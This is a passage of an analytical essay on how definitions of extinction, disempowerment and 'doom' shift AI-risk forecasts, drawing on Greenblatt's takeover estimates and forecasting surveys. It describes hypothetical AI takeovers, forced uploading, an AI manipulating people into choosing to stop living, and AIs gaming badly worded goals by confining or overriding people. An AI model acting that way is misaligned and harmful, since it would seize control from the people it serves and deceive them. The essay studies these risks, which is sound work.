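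An AI could also engineer the choice. One that wanted the Earth for itself but had promised not to kill anybody would have a motive to make people tired of living, and it might not need to lie. The philosopher Neil Levy gives the pursuit of truth and the quest for justice as examples of projects that never end, which would defeat Williams's first step. An AI that answered every scientific question first and ran the courts perfectly would end both projects for people. It could also provide companions so agreeable that few people wanted the trouble of a family. People might then meet the usual conditions for valid consent even though the AI had arranged their options to make stopping attractive.

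Near-perfect agreement to stop would be a warning sign. If one person in a million wanted to carry on, 8,000 people would remain, and people have never agreed that closely about anything important. If all eight billion stopped within a few decades, the most likely explanation would be that something had influenced them all at once, and in a world run by an AI, the AI would be the first cause to suspect. A slow decline would be less suspicious. If the population fell by 1% a year with no births, it would take about 2,300 years to go from eight billion to one, and probably longer, because the people who most wanted to live would continue the longest. That is far beyond Greenblatt's 300-year limit, so his extinction figure would exclude such a decline even if nobody had chosen it.

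## How much do the definitions change the headline numbers?

Greenblatt leaves willing uploads, chosen self-modification and chosen endings out of his extinction figure. He is estimating only what happens after an AI takeover, so the effect on the figure depends on how often those outcomes would follow one. Redwood Research's notes include most of his arithmetic, so we can check.

### Greenblatt's 25% and 50%

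Both headline figures, 25% for extinction and 50% for deaths, assume a takeover, and the notes don't estimate how likely one is.

The main danger Greenblatt considers is industrial expansion. An AI with all the power might build until the oceans boiled, which would kill everyone unless it had some reason to keep people alive. He thinks it is perhaps 85% likely to have at least a small reason, either because it cares about people a little or because someone else, such as aliens it meets, would reward it for keeping them alive. He puts the chance that a small reason isn't enough at about 20%, because the AI might be in a hurry, be racing other AIs, or never get round to protecting people. The chance that small motives exist and suffice is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, or "around 70%".

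He then gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, and this lowers the 20% to about 15%. He also allows that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't show how he divides the 25%.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more generally |
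|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people in expectation |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed in ways that amount to killing them | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including the 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. Adding the three risks slightly overstates the total, because humanity can only die out once. If the three causes were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 77.5%, so the chance of extinction would be 22.5%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in his guesses.

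He estimates that about 35% of people die in the 75% of cases without extinction, so expected deaths are 25% + (0.75 × 35%) = 51% of people, or about half.

He doesn't derive the 35%, but it roughly follows from his other figures. They imply that, outside the extinction cases, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and hostile motives perhaps 3%. The share of people who escape all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 64%, so about 36% die.

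An ordinary risk estimate also depends on the probability of a takeover. In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put it at about 35% within ten years and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's figures gives about a 9% chance of extinction and about an 18% chance that any given person now alive dies. A journalist could accurately report the same beliefs as a 35%, 18% or 9% risk.

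### What if every forced upload counted as a death?

Greenblatt says this would make little difference to his numbers. The only uploads that would change category are those that people didn't agree to but would accept on reflection, because he already counts other forced uploads as deaths.

If everyone were uploaded in this way in 10% of the takeovers he counts as non-extinction, reclassifying those as extinction would raise its probability from 25% to about 33% and expected deaths from 51% to about 56%. If it happened in 1% of them, both figures would rise by less than one percentage point. So Greenblatt must think such uploads are rare.

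His main reason is that an AI would save little by uploading people. He estimates what each option would cost as a share of the resources the AI could eventually reach:

| What the AI keeps | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| The Earth in good condition | Probably under a billionth |
| Human bodies, in shelters | Less than keeping the Earth |
| Uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

Nearly all of what an AI would lose by keeping people's bodies alive comes from delay, because distant galaxies move permanently out of its reach while it waits. Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Sparing the Earth and building more in space would probably delay it by less than a year, and he is fairly sure the delay would be less than three years. Feeding and housing people afterwards would use almost no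 resources on a cosmic scale. Uploading takes time too, because the AI has to find and scan everyone before they die. An AI that cared enough to upload everybody would therefore usually care enough to keep their bodies alive.

But the figures in the table seem to work against this argument. If bodies take up to a thousand times as many resources as uploads, some AIs would provide uploads but not bodies. Greenblatt gives 85% to at least a small motive and 30% to a large one, which leaves 55% in between. For illustration, suppose the smallest of these motives is worth a trillionth of the AI's resources, and the 55% is spread evenly over the nine factors of ten between a trillionth and a thousandth. Each factor of ten then contains about 6% of takeovers, so the thousandfold gap between uploads and bodies contains about 18%. Not all of those uploads would change category, since some people would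 agree to uploading beforehand and others would never accept it, but the change could be substantial.

In an earlier exchange, Greenblatt estimated that sheltering everyone would cause a delay between one and 1,000 times as long as scanning everyone. If the delay is ten times as long, the same calculation gives 6% of takeovers, and if the delays are equal, it gives none. His conclusion therefore depends on the two delays being similar. If scanning were much quicker, the treatment of uploads would matter a good deal more than he suggests.

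### Doubts about the costs

The commenter who raised the three-option case was surprised that the gap could be so small. They compared keeping people alive for generations with storing them "on ice" and never running them unless a buyer appeared. Greenblatt's point about delay largely persuaded them, but they still thought it might matter a lot whether the AI could take the Earth apart first or had to start with the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt replied that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume. The commenter accepted that the AI would lose only a small fraction of the galaxies, but pointed out that this was still a large number.

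Another commenter doubted that an AI which cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of her fruit budget on apples, because she buys only peaches. An AI could likewise prefer a universe with humans to an identical one without them, and still rather have an extra galaxy than the humans. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means caring enough to actually spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. This definition makes his 85% a stronger claim than it first appears.

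A third commenter calculated what else the AI could do with the matter that a person needs, which they put at eight tonnes, or 100 times the body weight of an 80 kg person. The best possible computer made from that matter could do as much in one second as all existing computers do in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that only uploaded humans would exist after a takeover. If that is right, nearly all survivors would be uploads, and whether humanity had survived would depend almost entirely on how we count them. Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans who met aliens would destroy them to use their planet for computing. He thinks it reasonably plausible that an AI would similarly respect the wishes of beings that already exist.

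Doubts about the AI's motives affect the numbers far more than doubts about uploads. One reader of the notes put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, made up of about 1% for preferences it acquired in training, 1% for deals with humans elsewhere who had solved alignment, and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens. If those figures replace Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that small motives exist and are enough to prevent extinction falls from 68% to between 8 and 12%. Nearly every takeover would then probably end in extinction under any of the definitions.

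### Extinction and a few captives in one category

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a different set of figures. He expects a superintelligent AI either to kill very few people or to kill nearly everyone:

- 29% for outright extinction, or for "a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions"
- 8% for the death of more than 1% but less than 99% of people
- 63% for the death of less than 1%

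One of his reasons is that few scenarios would kill only about half of humanity. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only some of the passengers. He also expects people to fight back desperately, which would give an AI a reason to kill the survivors.

The three figures add up to 100%, so they are not conditional on a takeover. Levin's one conditional figure is that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. We can reproduce it by treating the first two categories as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second: (29 + 4) / 37 = 89%. The same grouping gives a 78% chance (29 / 37) of extinction or a tiny captive remnant after a takeover.

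Levin's 78% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, because Levin's first category includes human zoos and Greenblatt counts a captive remnant as survival. If zoos made up a third of that category, Levin's figure for extinction after a takeover would be about 52%. His figure for deaths would hardly change, since he describes the zoos as holding only a tiny fraction of humanity. The two men disagree about deaths, which Levin puts at 89% and Greenblatt at 50%, but we can't tell how much they disagree about extinction because Levin didn't separate it from the zoos.

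### One hundred invented futures

Holding the forecast fixed is the clearest way to isolate the effect of a definition. The table below divides 100 equally likely futures into seven groups. The numbers are invented to show how the same forecast can produce different headline numbers. "Without consent" means extinction under a consent-based definition like Greenblatt's, applied to all 100 futures rather than only to takeovers. In this example, people who modify themselves leave *Homo sapiens* altogether, and people who choose to upload or modify themselves keep control of their future.

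| Future | Number | Biological extinction | Extinction without consent | Lineage extinction | Unchosen extinction or disempowerment | Total extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans, in control | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Everyone uploads by choice | 20 | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| Everyone modifies themselves by choice | 5 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Everyone chooses to stop, and no intelligent life is left | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
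| AI takeover with powerless survivors | 10 | – | – | – | 10 | – |
| AI takeover with forced uploads who never approve | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| AI takeover in which everyone dies and the AI continues | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| **Probability** | **100%** | **50%** | **24%** | **21%** | **34%** | **1%** |

A forecaster with these expectations could give any figure from 1% to 50% as her probability of extinction, or 34% if asked about extinction or disempowerment.

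The two definitions give similar totals, 24% and 21%, but they classify five futures differently: the four with forced uploads and the one with the chosen ending. If the chosen ending had been as likely as the forced uploads, the totals would have been equal and would not have shown this difference.

Total extinction is only 1% because the table counts the victorious AI as life. If AI isn't alive but uploads are, the figure rises to 21%. If no computer program is alive, it rises to 45%, because the 24 futures populated only by uploads then contain no life either. The definition of life can therefore move the figure by 44 points even if people's expectations about what will happen stay the same.

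### The same people asked about different outcomes

Real forecasters rarely explain their estimates in this much detail, but some have estimated several outcomes at once. We can then see how much the choice of outcome changes the estimate, because the beliefs behind the numbers are the same.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published his views on "doom". He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, of most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, and of humanity having irreversibly damaged its future by then at 46%. These outcomes overlap, so the figures can't be added. Takeovers accounted for 11 of the 20 points, so he expected most people to survive about half of all takeovers. If every takeover damages the future irreversibly, at least 24 of the 46 points came from something else, such as people handling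 a world with powerful AI badly.

Christiano's probability of doom was either 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome counted as doom. He also warned that he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next, so the choice of outcome changed his estimate about as much as his own day-to-day variation did. These figures are now out of date. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, although people could permanently lose control and still survive.

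Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). A commenter who thought this overconfident put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, which is one sixth of the commenter's p(doom). The two give nearly the same probability of extinction by 2050, even though the commenter's p(doom) is five times Buterin's.

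The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately about catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The median estimate for catastrophe, the broader outcome, was four times the estimate for extinction among experts and nearly six times among superforecasters. Comparable Metaculus figures from about that time were 3.99% and 1.9%.

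### How 20% against 0.12% became 40% against 30%

The largest change comes from a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

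The institute also asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The medians were 40% and 30%, so the earlier 170-fold disagreement had almost disappeared.

The definition can't account for all of the sceptics' increase from 0.12% to 30%, because the horizon changed at the same time. The sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group did, so a rough calculation can assume a perfectly even spread. About 2.3 percentage points of the 30% would then fall in the 77 years before 2100. On that assumption, broadening the outcome raised the sceptics' figure about 19-fold, from 0.12% to 2.3%, and lengthening the horizon raised it another 13-fold, to 30%. Their probability before 2100 was probably lower than an even spread suggests, because they expected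 AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future only in 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. In that case the longer horizon accounts for more of the increase and the broader outcome for less.

The study has a cleaner test, which changes the outcome but keeps the time horizon fixed. The institute asked the same people for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. Changing the outcome raised the concerned group's median by a factor of 1.6 and the sceptics' by a factor of about eight, but the concerned group's median was still 32 times the sceptics'.

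Greenblatt thought the study's main definition missed most of what worries him. Because it covers only extinction and unrecoverable collapse, he estimated that it captured about a quarter of the existential catastrophe from AI takeover that he expects. By default, he expects a takeover to produce a booming economy and to leave some humans alive. He listed several cases that the definition would miss:

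- AIs kill billions of people, take nearly all the resources, and leave the rest of humanity a billionth or a trillionth.
- AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully, and end up owning almost everything without killing anyone.
- AIs keep existing people alive because they want them for something, perhaps to gloat at.
- AIs kill nearly everyone but freeze some people, and later restore a human population with moderate resources.

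The "quarter" fits Greenblatt's later estimate that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. He noticed that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him, so it would be wrong to multiply their 20% by four and report that they expected an 80% chance of catastrophe. Their 32% for mass death was not far above their 20%, which suggests that most of them expected a catastrophic AI to leave few people alive.

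### Who answers, when and on what assumptions

Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together produce very different figures even when the wording is similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for the three versions of its question, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
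|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice that in the first, though it should be lower, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could lead to the outcome. The three-point difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance in who received which version. The phrasing raised the answers, perhaps because the words "inability to control" bring a vivid scenario to mind. In a far more extreme example from the same paper, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

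A different audience changes the result even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median answer to nearly the same question was in the 40–60% band before the event, and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years since the researchers answered.

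This kind of self-selection probably didn't affect the researchers' own figures much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

The 59 respondents to the February 2026 summit survey gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, so the definition made a large difference to that person's estimate. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The survey differs from the one behind the researchers' 5% in its respondents,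 date, deadline and meaning of disempowerment, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the definition.

The next table lists comparisons in which most other things stayed the same.

| What changed | Comparison | Figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Tournament experts: over 10% die, or fewer than 5,000 left | 12% and 3% | 4 |
| Outcome | 2024 concerned group: over 60% die, or extinction or collapse | 32% and 20% | 1.6 |
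| Respondents | Tournament, extinction by 2100: experts or superforecasters | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| Respondents | Extinction or disempowerment: Harvard audience or AI researchers | About 50% and 5% | 10 |
| Horizon | Tournament experts, extinction: by 2100 or by 2050 | 3% and 1.1% | 3 |
| Horizon | Tournament superforecasters, extinction: by 2100 or by 2050 | 0.38% and 0.03% | 13 |
| Conditions | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100: if human-level AI arrives by 2070, or with no condition | 1% and 0.225% | 4 |
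| Conditions | Experts, the same | 6% and 2% | 3 |

The comparisons are imperfect because, as Hadshar notes, the conditional questions came from a post-tournament survey that fewer people answered and that didn't define extinction. The rows on respondents leave out the two groups in the 2024 study because the institute recruited them for their disagreement, so its selection partly determined the size of the gap between them.

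Even so, the table suggests that changing the outcome usually matters less than changing the respondents, and about as much as changing the horizon or the conditions. It doesn't measure the effect of counting uploads. All of these surveys varied how many people die or lose power, but none asked the same people for estimates with and without uploads counted as human.

Newer forecasts show how much depends on assumptions about progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026, which asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. These are the median expert's answers:

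| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The survey has no extinction figure. Applying the experts' four-to-one ratio from the 2022 tournament to the 10% would give an extinction estimate of about 2.5%, but the two panels may not have had similar views, and the ratio may have changed in four years.

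Press reports often omit the details needed for such comparisons. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate of the risk that everyone dies, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the horizon as ten years. The institute's 10% is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, and only if progress is rapid. The researcher was therefore far more pessimistic than the median expert, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would think they agreed.

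### Takeovers and good futures

In the 100 invented futures, switching from biological extinction to the consent-based definition lowers the figure by 26 points, all from futures without a takeover.

| | Share of the 34 takeovers | Share of the 66 other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Biological extinction | 71% | 39% |
| Extinction without consent | 71% | 0% |
| Lineage extinction | 59% | 2% |

After a takeover, probably either everyone is dead or people with ordinary bodies are alive and powerless, and nearly all definitions classify these outcomes in the same way. The invented set leaves out the hardest cases, forced uploads that people later accept, but these would matter only if they were common, and Greenblatt's argument about resources implies that they aren't. Anyone who accepts the argument about eight tonnes of matter should expect the definitions to have a much larger effect.

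Willing uploads, by contrast, become more likely as people gain wealth, time and better technology, so whether the definition matters can depend on the forecast's horizon. If from 2060 there is a 0.1% chance each year that the last biological human uploads willingly, and nothing else threatens humanity, the chance of biological extinction is about 4% by 2100 and about 61% by 3000. Under a consent-based definition, the chance of extinction is zero at both dates.

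Takeover risk probably builds up much sooner. Christiano thought almost all of it fell within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. If so, extending a forecast from 2100 to 3000 would add little risk of takeover but could add a great deal of willing uploading. This problem would therefore affect the 2024 study's thousand-year question more than its question about 2100. A sceptic who expected people to leave their bodies behind by 2800 may or may not have counted that as a major fall in population, and which they did can't be determined from the published medians.

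The 61% is probably too high, since a few thousand refusers with healthy children could keep the species going indefinitely. If such a community survived in half of the 20 futures in which everyone chooses to upload, biological extinction would fall from 50% to 40%, and none of the other columns would change.

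## Which definition should a forecast or a safety goal use?

A definition of extinction that suits a forecaster may be dangerous for an engineer who instructs an AI to prevent extinction. The forecaster needs a definition that lets someone else score her prediction, while the engineer needs one that the AI can't satisfy by doing something nobody wanted.

### Four requirements

A good definition would meet at least these requirements:

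- *Checkable*: someone can find out whether the outcome has happened, preferably soon afterwards.
- *Usable by people with different ethics*: a Catholic and a transhumanist can estimate the same probability without first agreeing on what makes a future good.
- *In line with what people care about*: the futures people dread fall on one side of the definition and the ones they would welcome fall on the other.
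- *Not satisfiable by manipulated approval*: an AI can't turn a bad outcome into a good one by changing what people say about it.

Checkable wording often misses what people care about, even in ordinary forecasting. In its mid-2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, even though it was important evidence for anyone who wanted to know whether governments would step in.

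The table gives a rough score for a biological definition like Metaculus's, a consent-based one like Greenblatt's and a lost-potential one like Ord's.

| Requirement | Biological | Consent-based | Lost potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Good | Poor | Very poor |
| Usable by people with different ethics | Fairly good | Mixed | Poor |
| In line with what people care about | Poor | Fairly good | Good for people who share its values |
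| Not satisfiable by manipulated approval | Good | Poor without safeguards | Depends on who judges the future |

The biological definition counts living human bodies, so people can agree on the count even if they disagree about whether an upload is the original person. An AI can't satisfy the definition by persuading people, because their opinion of the AI doesn't affect the count. But the definition treats a world where everyone willingly uploaded the same as one where everyone was massacred. It also counts a few thousand prisoners as survival, so an AI could satisfy it by keeping captives.

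The consent-based definition handles both willing uploads and massacres sensibly. But it is much harder to check, because a judge in 2100 would have to establish what people understood when they agreed, or what they would have thought if no AI had edited them. Safeguards against manipulation add to the judge's work. The definition also isn't neutral, since someone who believes that scanning kills the person won't accept that consent makes it survival.

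In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a definition based on lost value ties the study of risk to one group's values. They doubt that many people would agree with Bostrom that a billion sustainable, equitable years without major technological progress belong in the same category as nuclear extinction. They want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from whether it would be bad.

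This is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't remove every moral question, because someone still has to decide who counts as human. But that decision can be a stipulation. A Catholic, for example, can estimate how many bodies will be alive without believing that only bodies matter.

Greaves acknowledges a related problem with measuring other catastrophes against premature extinction. The comparison works only if extinction would be enormously bad. Some people may not accept this because they think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that humans do other animals more harm than good. For them, an event "about as bad as extinction" might not be very bad.

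Greaves also imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which by chance affects who is later born and leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. If an existential catastrophe is any event that causes a huge loss of value, helping the stranger was one. She finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless. It is a serious defect for a forecaster, because nobody could trace such a chain of causes to score the forecast. A definition based on *expected* value avoids this problem because people can apply it at the time, but they then have to agree on the probabilities as well as the values.

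### Why the institute gave up on Ord's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute dropped Ord's wording because it couldn't write satisfactory rules for recognising an "unrecoverable dystopia" or lost potential. In the discussion under its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Josh Rosenberg says that interviews with experts didn't solve the problem, which was especially hard for lost potential.

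A judge in 2099 could use surveys and prison records to show that life under a world government was bad, but not that the government would last forever. To decide whether humanity had lost its potential, she would also have to compare the actual future with better futures that never happened.

Nobody could confirm the million-year collapse in the institute's final definition either, but forecasters know what they are estimating, because population and GDP are numbers. The institute's "concerned" advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, though Greenblatt disagreed.

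The institute tried to include some of what it had left out. One survey in the study covered outcomes in which people's average rating of their own lives fell below 4 out of 10. Pollsters could measure this, so it is a reasonable substitute for "dystopia" in most cases. But it would miss a case in which an AI had rewired everyone to be delighted with its rule, because the average would be close to 10.

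Another question in the study was when AI would have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. Greenblatt asked whether this included cases where people defer to AI advisers that actually represent their interests, slowly enhance themselves until they become artificial intelligences, or choose aligned AIs as their successors. Rosenberg conceded that the wording allowed for good outcomes in which people defer to AI, and that it was ambiguous about cases where AI merges with humans.

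By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was asking how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian by 2040. This is a more checkable question about one kind of political disaster, because anyone can look up the answer. The index doesn't show whether a dictatorship is permanent, but a forecast about a particular year can be settled without knowing that.

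### Does anything depend on the choice?

Nate Soares doesn't think explanations of the basic danger need a caveat about the contested cases. In his reply to Greenblatt, he called the idea of AIs selling copies of us to aliens "exotic enough and death-flavored enough" to leave out, although he was happy to acknowledge it. He thought that he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave people as something like zoo animals.

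In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt also plays down the importance of his numbers, saying that your actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or to cause extinction with a probability of 10% or 90%. In any of these cases, humans would lose control of their future, which would probably be much less good. One sceptic in the institute's study similarly argued that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

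This reasoning is convincing for someone deciding whether to try to prevent a takeover, but less so for other decisions. Greenblatt mentions measures that wouldn't stop a takeover in the long run but could reduce deaths from failed attempts. How much to spend on them depends on how many people would otherwise die. He also told the institute that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and found the focus on extinction "confusing and possibly misleading". So he thinks it is worth carefully distinguishing extinction from disempowerment, even if it isn't worth working out the exact death toll.

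The definition also matters when people set a limit on acceptable risk. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online survey from December 2025, asked for the mildest outcome that respondents would call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not include disempowerment. Another question asked what probability of doom would make it unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Only a handful of people answered, and their median was 1%. One respondent gave 80%, but for them "doom" was mostly a mild loss of control in which AI would probably help to end poverty and ageing. If a regulator adopted that 80% limit and took "doom" to mean mass death, it would permit risks that the respondent did not have in mind.

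A commenter on the polls asked whether any decisions depended on one of the listed outcomes, in which an AI freezes everyone while it overheats the Earth and thaws them later. The commenter thought that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead, so outcomes between extinction and a good future wouldn't last. If so, how we classify those outcomes makes little difference. But Greenblatt disputes this prediction about how AIs will behave, and a definition that assumed the prediction was true couldn't help us find out which of them is right.

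### Laws and instructions

Small differences in a definition's wording matter more when people have to obey it. Suppose a law forbids any AI project with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Under a biological definition, a company could break this law by offering an uploading service that everyone chose to use. A consent-based definition would protect the company but would also give it a reason to seek consent when people were most likely to give it. Under a lost-potential definition, a court would have to decide what humanity's future is for. The company could also use Bostrom's definition to argue that the law was an existential risk, if enforcing it would permanently halt technological progress.

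Bad wording is even riskier in instructions to a powerful AI. A badly worded forecast produces a misleading number, but an AI with a badly worded goal may look for the easiest way to meet it. An AI told to prevent biological extinction could lock 5,000 people in a shelter and forbid them to upload. One told to get people's approval on reflection could rely on its own prediction that they would approve. One told to protect humanity's potential might sacrifice people now alive for a future it judged more valuable.

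A safer instruction would require the AI to keep people alive in their present bodies unless they had freely agreed beforehand to something else, and to leave them able to change their minds and to replace the AI. This is too strict as a definition of death, because it would count a man as dead even if he had been uploaded by force and was glad of it. But the strictness is useful in an instruction, because an AI that wrongly waits can usually upload someone later, whereas one that wrongly uploads someone can't undo a destructive scan. The rule would do the most harm to people who are dying and can't say what they want.

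### What the public hears

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies, in a post, of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and gave a widely reported estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10%.

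According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside increasingly hear it as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had told them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Lawmakers were hearing it too, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for his colleagues.

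The article also says that influential figures have echoed Hubinger's position for years. But one of its examples is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies.

Soares is right that nobody who read these warnings needed a footnote about alien zoos. The public would gain much more from knowing whether a figure refers to everyone dying or to people losing control. Someone who hears "25% doom" and imagines her children dead may trust the next warning less if she later learns that the figure included outcomes where people live comfortably under AI rule.

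Even careful readers lose track of the conditions on an estimate. One person who commented on Greenblatt's notes had to reread them to check whether the 25% chance of extinction assumed a takeover. The commenter suggested repeating the condition in the conclusion so that people who skimmed the post wouldn't misunderstand the estimate.

Axios reports that Hinton has said anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Even if he is right, careful definitions are still useful because they let a forecaster state which outcome she is guessing about.

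### Reporting several probabilities

Another option is to report the outcomes separately instead of choosing one definition. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a commenter wanted separate figures for AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover and the loss of all future value, because the numbers are probably quite different.

There is a precedent. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked the institute's two groups about a list of outcomes by 2100, worded so that no two could both happen. These are some of the medians:

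| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

A single figure would have hidden where the groups disagreed. Their estimates of the chance that AI itself would cause extinction were hundreds of times apart, but their estimates of whether powerful AI would exist were close. The sceptics were more worried about misuse making people miserable.

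The survey also separated the effect of the definition from that of the time horizon. The sceptics' median for all the bad outcomes together, including large falls in population and well-being, was 7.6% before 2100, well above the 2.3% implied by spreading the risk evenly over the longer horizon. Broadening the outcome therefore multiplied their original 0.12% by about 60, and lengthening the horizon multiplied the result by only about four.

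But the list did not cover uploads or altered humans. Some sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which Rosenberg and colleagues say "does not cleanly fit the resolution criteria" of their questions. A better list would include direct questions about biological survival, continuation in another form, consent and control.

The February 2026 summit survey's question about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" shows how this could work. A forecaster could answer four questions instead:

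1. *Biological survival*: will at least 5,000 living members of *Homo sapiens* exist on 1 January 2100?
2. *Continuation in another form*: if not, will at least 5,000 running uploads or altered descendants of humans exist?
3. *Consent*: if people have left their species, died out or lost control, did nearly all of them agree to this beforehand, with independent advice and a decent alternative?
4. *Control*: could people, including uploads and altered humans, replace the AI systems that hold power if most of them wanted to?

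The fourth question is about what people *could* do, so an AI can't change the answer by making them content. A similar test, which Greenblatt suggested to the institute, counts AIs as being in control when they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg thought this was a helpful direction. On its own, the test might also count AIs as being in control when they run the power stations and hospitals exactly as people ask. The new questions also drop the word "permanent", because a judge can check who holds power on a given date but not who will hold it for ever.

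Here is how one forecaster might answer, with invented numbers:

| On 1 January 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Biological humans, with people in control | 62% |
| Biological humans, who willingly handed control to AI | 4% |
| Biological humans, after AI took control | 14% |
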